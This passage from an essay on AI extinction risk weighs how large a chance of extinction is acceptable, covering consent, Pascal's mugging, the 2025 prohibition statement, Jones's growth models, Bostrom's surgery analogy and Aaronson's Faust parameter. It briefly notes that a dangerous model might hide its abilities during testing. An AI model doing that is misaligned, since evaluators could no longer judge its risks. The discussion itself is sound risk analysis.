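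Repetition makes a small risk large. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the chance that it happens within 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%, and after 69 years extinction is more likely than survival. Häggström makes the same point about releases of new models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every new GPT, Claude or Gemini carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 of them.

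These sums assume that each year or release carries its own independent risk. But our uncertainty could instead be about a single fact. If there is a 1% chance that superintelligence of a certain kind kills everyone on its first day and a 99% chance that it never will, then using it for 50 years carries the same 1% risk as using it for one day. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since new models bring new dangers but also have things in common with models that have already proved harmless. Shulman and Thornley spread a century's risk evenly over its decades, but they give reasons why the rate might change. The worst period for AI may be more than a decade away, but people may also be better prepared by then.

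Repetition therefore matters less to whether we should take a 1% risk once than to how we should count the risk. A limit has to cover the combined risk from every company and every release. If the annual risk stays at 1%, human extinction is almost certain eventually.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the warnings matter even to people who think they are probably unfounded. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares people content to hope that the danger never arises to a driver who heads for a cliff because the car is "bound to run out of gas" before it gets there.

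### Russian roulette and consent

Russell's better-known comparison is about consent. In February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He called this "a total dereliction of duty". In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he said that the heads of AI companies were doing it "without our permission".

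Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% chance of death, which is within the range of figures that Hinton and Amodei have given for various disasters. A 1% chance would correspond to one bullet in a hundred chambers. But Russell's objection is that a few companies are imposing the risk on everyone, whereas people who play Russian roulette choose to take it. A lower chance of death would not mean that people had consented.

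Bostrom rejects the comparison. He says developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent". If anything, the surgery analogy makes this omission more noticeable, because surgeons ask patients for consent before operating.

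One argument is that consent matters separately from the odds. Risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Hansson argues that this leaves out who does what to whom. Alluding to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on imposing risk, he writes that risks do not just exist, because people take them, run them or impose them on others. He argues that it makes a moral difference whether someone who wants to earn a fortune gambles with her own life or with somebody else's. In debates about nuclear power, he adds, supporters have pointed to how small the risks are, while opponents have questioned the act of risking a calamity at all.

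Hansson's example is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman results in fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), but Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse because it would be unfair to him. AI differs in that the people who run the labs would die with everyone else. If there is any unfairness, it is that they chose the gamble and stand to gain more than most if it succeeds.

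### If every act puts someone at risk

A right not to be put at risk without consent would forbid nearly everything if it covered even the slightest risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates the victim's rights. If even the smallest probability violates them, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live.

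The obvious remedy is to say that the right against risk begins at some level of probability. Nozick did not think the natural-rights tradition could supply that threshold. The tradition treats even the theft of a penny or a pin as a violation, so it sets no minimum size for certain harms, and it would be odd to set one for harms that are only probable. Another remedy is to let people infringe such rights as long as they compensate the victims. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, a 2016 paper, finds serious practical problems with both remedies and concludes that paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can justify a threshold. Compensation would be impossible after extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

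Contract theories, which base morality on agreement, have a similar difficulty. If they require everyone's actual agreement, every person has a veto. You could stop me from driving and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, and we would end up in what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

One can instead ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose a society's rules without knowing which position they will hold or how likely each position is, and they make the worst position as good as possible. In John Harsanyi's version, they know the probabilities, and he concluded that they would choose the rules with the highest expected benefit. Applied to AI, Rawls's rule seems to favour refusing the risk if everyone dying early is the worst possible outcome. Harsanyi's could favour accepting it if the benefits were large enough. T. M.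 Scanlon asked whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action, but a healthy child and a dying patient might each have good grounds to reject what the other wants. These approaches therefore leave the original dispute unresolved, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Rawls's and Harsanyi's imagined choices help much in judging real risks.

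Hansson keeps the right but allows exceptions, and tries to work out what would justify them. A larger benefit to society isn't enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours for other people's profit. But if every risk had to benefit the person it endangers, traffic would stop, since a stranger's car journey doesn't help a pedestrian. People can, however, exchange risks. A driver accepts some danger from other drivers and in return may put them in similar danger. The exchange can also be indirect. Suppose Ann lives near a factory that makes something Ben uses and she doesn't, and Ben lives far away, near a factory that makes something Ann uses and he doesn't. Each puts up with some pollution for the other's benefit.

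Exchange alone would still allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside that society. Hansson therefore adds fairness in his final version, in which nobody should face a risk unless it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking ...".

This answers the paralysis objection for driving and much of industry, but it doesn't obviously excuse AI. Most people impose no comparable danger on the staff of AI companies, so the risks aren't exchanged like for like. A company could reply that everyone will share in the cures and the wealth. By Hansson's standard, it would have to give each person sufficient reason to accept her own exposure, including a fair share of the gains. A large total benefit would not be enough. A 1% risk might pass this demanding test if the benefits were large and widely shared, and Hansson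 gives no probability above which a risk must fail. But he developed the rule with cars and factories in mind, where the system of exchange survives the accidents. Extinction would end that system, which is a reason to doubt that the rule applies to it.

Häggström wants democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not ask for unanimity, since giving everyone a veto would block all large engineering projects. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. That would still leave a minority who never agreed, and children too young to be asked. Voters would also have to consent to odds that nobody can state with confidence.

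### Pascal's mugging

Another objection to the argument from size is that it would let far-fetched risks determine every decision. If any non-zero chance of an enormous loss is enough to forbid an action, a far-fetched risk is enough too, because no one can prove that its probability is exactly zero.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a slim chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. In 2007 Yudkowsky named a version with finite stakes "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom retold it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an immense reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life has an expected gain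 of 1,000 days, which is well worth a wallet. The mugger can always promise more days if Pascal thinks the chance is even smaller.

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the willingness to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. It is hard to avoid. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten instead. That seems a good trade. They then offer you a chance to save ten times as many lives at 99% of the previous odds, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the one before, but after 2,000 of them you have given up a certain rescue for a chance of less than one in 500 million.

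In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every way of valuing such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, which means accepting the whole series of trades. It may be timid, which means at some point turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism has consequences even harder to accept. Bradley Monton argued for rejecting it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), where he proposed treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

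Monton's proposal matches how people behave, but it needs a cut-off, and which risks fall below it depends on how we divide them up. A person who ignores one-in-a-million chances one at a time may ignore a million of them, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 63%. Hansson adds that even if he had checked a revolver and was satisfied that it was empty, he would say no if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, and he would not think himself inconsistent. People set aside remote possibilities in order to think at all, but they reasonably reconsider them when the stakes rise. On that account, we should be least willing to ignore a small chance when the outcome is extinction.

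### Is one in a million too high?

Defenders of the view reply that the objection doesn't apply to them, because 1% and 10% are not tiny. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, and a 1% chance is a hundred times as large. Shulman and Thornley put an American's chance of dying in a car accident over a decade at about 0.1%, and people wear seat belts because of it. Häggström thinks the present risk from AI is well into double digits. Yudkowsky and Soares's website *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* says that a 5% chance would be enough to shut down the field, and that people in Silicon Valley trade such numbers like baseball cards and lose sight of what they mean.

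The reply works if the numbers are sound. A critic can say that the mugger's promise is worthless because he has no evidence for it, however large a probability he claims, and that a p(doom) of 10% is just as unsupported. That is an objection to the estimate, not to the claim that a real 10% chance is too high.

The reply does not help when the chances are much smaller. The table shows the expected loss, first counting only people alive now and then including the 10¹⁶ future people in Bostrom's estimate.

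| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8.2 billion people | Expected lives lost, including future people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 1,000 trillion |
| 1% | 82 million | 100 trillion |
| One in a million | 8,200 | 10 billion |
| One in 10³⁰ | practically none | practically none |

Häggström calculates that, with a world population of roughly eight billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. He does not conclude from this calculation that such a risk is forbidden, because philosophers have not worked out how to handle tiny probabilities of vast losses, but he thinks it deserves very serious weight. He says his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk. Those bounds are nearly thirty orders of magnitude apart.

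If each future person's life counts fully, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worse in expectation than the certain death of everyone now alive. Under some of Bostrom's estimates, which include the settlement of other galaxies, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. By that standard, even crossing the street would be too risky. In 2013 Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. Häggström has said he is "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally.

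A very small chance can also be a reason to build AI. Aaronson accepts his 2% partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers that could wipe it out. If a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone were enough to forbid building it, a two-in-a-million chance that it prevents a plague from killing everyone would be enough to require building it. Nobody can compare probabilities that small for a technology that doesn't exist yet. So when the chance of extinction is one in a million, the rule that any chance is too high doesn't clearly settle whether to build AI.

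This gap may not matter much for some time, since no AI company can show that its risk is anywhere near that low. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers and doubts that their current tests could meet it. Testers cannot try every situation a model will face in use, and a model clever enough to be dangerous might hide its abilities during a test. Some industries work to numerical safety limits, but they have ways of measuring the risk.

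### Calls for a prohibition

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, dated 22 October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the plan has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Hinton and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

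The signatories ask for much more than those of the May 2023 statement, who wanted extinction risk to be a priority but proposed no particular action. The condition about scientific consensus fits the worry that a mistake would be final. The condition about the public fits the argument from consent, and the Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

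Still, signing doesn't commit anyone to the view that even a small chance of extinction is too high. The institute's list of concerns starts with people losing their jobs and their power over their own lives, and covers civil liberties, dignity and national security before extinction. A person could sign because of any of these other concerns while thinking extinction very unlikely. The signatories also didn't call for a permanent ban or say how small the risk would have to be. Two scientists might agree that a system is safe when one means a 1% risk and the other means a one-in-a-million risk.

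Others have proposed ways to make a ban binding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban in the United States. Häggström wants strict regulation there first, because the leading companies are American, and binding international agreements soon after.

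A reader replied to *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), an online forum post sharing the October text, with poll figures. Only 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought superhuman AI should at least wait until its safety is proven. If these figures are right, the "buy-in" that the signatories require does not exist yet. The signatories did not say how large a majority they would need, or whether people in countries without an AI industry would have a vote.

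## The view that a sizeable chance is worth taking

People who hold this view are willing to accept some risk because they think everyone alive is already on course to die and superintelligence might change that. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, many people would die because of a ban. A 1% chance of extinction means an expected 82 million deaths, about as many as now occur every 16 months. This comparison understates the harm of extinction, because people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, and extinction would kill the children as well.

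Two researchers have tried to calculate how much. The economist Charles Jones began with wealth, and Bostrom with length of life.

### Jones's growth model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined a planner who decides for everyone how long to run a powerful AI. While it runs, the average person's consumption grows by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a fixed risk of killing everyone. When the planner stops the AI, the growth and the danger end, and if humanity has survived, people keep their new standard of living permanently.

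Call the growth rate g, the annual risk δ and the number of years T. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level, and u(c) the value of a year of life at that level, with death counted as zero. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives. Running the AI for slightly longer puts u(c) at risk at the rate δ. It also raises consumption at the rate g, which is worth g × u′(c) × c, where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The planner should stop when the loss equals the gain:

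u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put it at about 6 for an American today. He started from a standard value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, and divided that by average annual consumption of about $40,000.

The answer then depends on how much people gain from getting richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, however rich people already are. In that case u(c) = 6 + ln c, and u′(c) × c is always 1, so the stopping rule becomes

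6 + ln c = g/δ

With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10. The planner runs the AI until ln c reaches 4, when people are about 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years (4/0.10), and the chance of extinction over that time is about one in three (1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.33).

Jones called his risk figures "completely made up", and said that by choosing 10% growth he was giving AI the benefit of the doubt. The result is very sensitive to both assumptions. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ (growth divided by annual risk) is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. With 10% growth, the planner's decision changes at an annual risk of about 1.7%.

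A safer AI can lead the planner to accept more risk in total. If the risk of extinction is 0.5% a year, the planner would use AI for 140 years under the formula, with a 50% chance of extinction over that time. If humanity survived, people would then be 1.2 million times as rich as they are now. Anyone needing that much wealth seems unlikely, so logarithmic utility probably overstates the value of great wealth.

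### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than it does under logarithmic utility. The number γ describes how fast, and logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. If γ is 2, Jones's formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however much people consume. With the same 10% growth and 1% annual risk, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years and accepts a 2% chance.

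In a second model, Jones replaced the annual risk with a single risk at the moment when people start using the AI, and asked how high that risk could be and still be worth taking. AI either raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. In some versions it also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

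| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Nearly all of that comes from the longer lives, since the formula would still give an acceptable risk of about 26% for γ = 2 if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both affect how many years people live, whereas money matters less as people get richer.

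The economic case for taking a large risk depends mostly on AI helping people live longer. Someone who expects AI to make people rich, but doubts that it will extend their lives much, should accept a risk of only a few per cent on these assumptions.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026) makes the medical case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years of better health.

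His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now, or never. If L₀ is the number of years people can expect to live without it, L₁ the number they can expect if it goes well, and p the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, which means p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years and L₁ at 1,400, so the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

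The figure of 40 years is rough. Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result. People who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73, so the true figure is probably higher, but using 50 years would only lower the limit to 96%.

The 1,400-year figure matters much more. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's annual risk at about 0.07% for life, people would live for an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. Bostrom calls this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But no treatment has ever stopped a person from ageing. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years rather than 40, the limit would fall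 to 33%.

The rule also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Its limit is based on average life expectancy, which can rise even if most of the people taking the risk gain nothing. If only one person in ten got the treatment and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. If only one in a hundred got it, the limit would be 25%, and 99% of people would be running a one-in-four risk of death for no extra years.

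The model also has only two outcomes, death or a long life. Some readers objected that a superintelligence might obey a few powerful people who used it to dominate everyone else for centuries. If such a life would be worse than death, its probability should count for more than the same probability of extinction. Bostrom allows for life after success to be better than life now, but not worse. If it were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6%, or from 33% to 67% if success added only 20 years.

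Bostrom told one reader that saying a 97% risk is acceptable could be highly misleading, because the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions. The 97% is also the risk of human extinction, not of losing control of AI. He thinks the maximum tolerable chance of a superintelligence with the wrong aims could be even higher, since it might not kill everyone.

He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. In that post he called it "plausible" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life expectancy, but in the working paper he called it "clear".

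### Waiting for safer AI

A patient who could have the same operation next year from a better surgeon might wait. Most of Bostrom's paper is about whether to wait, and the risks he arrives at are often far below 97%.

In his first waiting model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk every year. Meanwhile people go on dying at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year, which would drop to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, his formula for the best launch date implies launching once the risk has fallen to

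(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Each person has about a one-in-40 chance of dying during a year's wait for the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the research lowers the risk enough to outweigh that. The waiting times in the table are Bostrom's, and the second column is calculated from the formula.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
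|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, nobody should launch while the risk is much above 19%. People who expect faster progress should insist on a lower risk. Those who think safety research is almost useless should accept a higher one, because they would gain so little by waiting. This result is uncomfortable because these people are also the most likely to want a ban.

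Bostrom then allows for the many people who care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. In his table of waiting times, the entry for a 50% risk that research can't reduce is therefore "never."

People may also value each extra year less as life gets longer. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a curve from studies of how people value their health, but the adjustment is mild. On that curve, a person would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. I suspect most people would refuse that gamble.

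In a fuller model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system that they could turn into superintelligence, because they can run tests on that system. The best plan is then often to build such a system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, developers run safety tests during the pause, and launch early if the system keeps passing or wait longer if it keeps failing.

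However, the burst of progress is an assumption. If safety research were no faster at that stage, there would be less reason to hurry towards it. Developers would also have to stop once they reached it, which competition between labs might prevent.

The option to wait also weakens Jones's case for a large gamble. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the growth model so that the planner could pause to work on safety and the economy could grow without advanced AI. Both changes reduced the risk worth accepting. Jones had pointed out that it might be best to delay until people could not make AI any safer, and to apply calculations like his only then.

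Some of the medical benefits might also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait. If people were confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could spend 50 years making AI safer, with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring now. A smaller advance that let people expect another 80 years rather than 40 would lower the launch threshold from 19% to 10%, if research still removed a tenth of the risk each year.

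Bostrom gives results for a sudden fall in the death rate, but doesn't estimate how likely one is. Readers complained that this left out the main alternative to his gamble. He replied that progress on ageing had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, that is a reason to use such AI for medicine while delaying superintelligence.

### Paying to lower the risk

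People can also spend more on safety instead of just waiting for it to improve. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that someone would build advanced AI. He noted that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

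How much to spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and people can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Even so, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%.

When Jones varied his assumptions at random, the average justified spending was more than 8%, and most cases justified at least 1%. The exceptions were mainly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He gave no weight to future generations in any of these figures. Nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy, so the exact percentages mean little, but he concluded that society was very likely spending too little.

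This later paper qualifies the first. A planner might accept a 25% risk in exchange for much longer lives and still think it reckless to take that risk without first trying to reduce it.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Bostrom's 40 years is an average over people with very different prospects. If we apply his waiting formula to individuals, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with eight years left should want to launch once the risk is down to 54%. Someone with 70 years left should hold out for 11%. If the risk were 50% today, the first person would launch at once and the second would wait 14 years, by which time the first would probably be dead. (Like Bostrom's own model, this assumes that a person's chance of dying stays the same from year to year.)

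Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict over when superintelligence should arrive. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want it sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. Many ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, and he argues that this favours an earlier launch. But an earlier launch would expose children to a much higher risk than is good for them, for the sake of people who can't wait.

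One reply is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, the young have the most to lose from a launch and the old have little to gain, so the best launch date moves significantly later.

Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how much risk a ten-year-old should bear to extend those lives.

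Jones found a similar divide between rich and poor. In his first model, when γ is 2, an American with average consumption would refuse an AI with a 2% annual risk. Someone who consumes half as much would accept it, at least for a while, because a year of life is worth only 2.5 times that person's annual consumption. This assumes that the poorer person's income would also grow by 10% a year. If the gains went mostly to the owners of AI companies, the poorer people with the most reason to accept the risk would be the least likely to benefit.

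### Future people and the person-affecting view

In his calculations, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and counts only people alive now. The view need not be selfish, because someone who holds it can care as much about a stranger in another country as about themselves. Its appeal is that it puts people who will certainly suffer and die ahead of people who may never exist.

Much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who could live in the future, so the change of approach surprised Häggström, among others. Bostrom has since said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He regards it as one part of a more complicated morality and wanted to see what followed from it. He says later work could include future generations in the analysis.

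He also argues that the view fits government behaviour better than the alternative does, because governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* criticises the idea that AI needs its own ethical framework, since people use ordinary ethical tools to judge housing policy, medical decisions and even war.

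Critics answer that caring less about future people is different from not caring at all. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for centuries, and most politicians would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if the people now alive would be perfectly happy. By Bostrom's rule, any earlier generation with a slim chance of living for a thousand years should also have risked everyone's future for it.

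One reader objected by comparing the gamble to an offer to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Each person's odds are the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction. Most people would find the offer monstrous, yet the gamble is worse in one respect, because the offer would leave survivors who could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even when the numbers match, and that the bargain would leave people with very unequal lives, which some people care about in itself. Both distinctions are fair, but neither gives any weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. Jones's planner also gives them no weight, treating the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones notes that many people feel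 the second is worse.

Even a modest concern for future people changes Bostrom's results a good deal. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 20 years, when the risk would be around 6%.

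Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, though. Jones's planner does count them, and they benefit from longer lives too. If AI doubled the lifespan of every future generation, a planner who valued all generations equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. But this again assumes the choice is now or never, and such a planner would lose very little by waiting for a safer system.

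### What people want for their children

Bostrom also considers that people alive today care about how their relatives fare, not just about their own survival. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

They may cancel out when the question is when to launch, but they don't show whether parents would accept the gamble at all. By the rule for launching now or never, a parent who wanted a child with 70 years left to have the longest possible life expectancy should accept a 95% chance that the child dies at once in exchange for a 5% chance that the child lives for 1,400 years. I doubt that many parents would. Most want their child to grow up safely, and perhaps to have children too, and a small chance of a very long life is a poor substitute for that.

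Häggström thinks ordinary people would reject the idea. He expects that, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would take for the chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, and people with a fatal illness might answer differently, but Bostrom has no survey showing that people want to maximise their expected years of life either. Häggström also argues that it would be paternalistic to launch superintelligence on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want.

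He also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed in a way that lets him deny having recommended it. Bostrom has accepted that people may well quote the paper carelessly. This is a real risk because "97%" and the comparison with surgery are much easier to remember than the assumptions behind them.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, Scott Aaronson gave a figure without using a model. He wrote that his "Faust parameter", the largest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

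The reward in this bargain is knowledge, such as the true quantum theory of gravity or an explanation of consciousness. Aaronson didn't mention longer lives or greater wealth in the definition, so his 2% can't be compared directly with Bostrom's 97%. Someone who would accept a 2% risk for knowledge alone might accept a higher one if AI also cured cancer. Aaronson's figure happens to be close to the 1.9% that Jones calculated for 10% growth with γ = 3.

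Aaronson shared the worry that refusing a technology can do harm. His example was the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They believed they were saving the world but, in his view, they made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change. The comparison is a reason to consider the harm of refusing AI, but it doesn't show that this harm would be greater than the risk of building it. Also, unlike extinction, dependence on fossil fuels can be reversed.

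Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's p(doom). In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was a risk he would accept, not his estimate of the risk. He then gave an estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with AI research, though with "extreme caution".

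Aaronson didn't claim much precision for the second figure. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had found it by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might, "thereby ensuring that both camps would sneer at me equally".

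## The view that stopping alone would not remove the danger

Unlike the planner in Jones's model, who can switch AI off for everyone, the head of an AI company can only withdraw that one company. Some of those who fear the technology most have concluded that withdrawing would make the world no safer, and perhaps less safe, so they continue to build AI while calling the risk grave.

People who build AI and hold this view ask how much the total risk would change if they withdrew. They may think a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable and still think it would be a mistake to quit, because the other companies would carry on, perhaps with less care.

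### The argument in the builders' own terms

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when he entered the field, he thought developers could change the odds of disaster, while others talked as if building AI were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Safeguards can make it harder for a terrorist to use a model to make a biological weapon, and careful training can make people less likely to lose control of it. He concluded that a company that built AI carefully, published its safety methods and argued for regulation could make the overall risk lower than if it had never existed, and this became Anthropic's founding rationale.

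He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

The other half of the argument is that if careful people abstain, others may build AI instead. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has reasoned similarly about its competitors. In a statement quoted by Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

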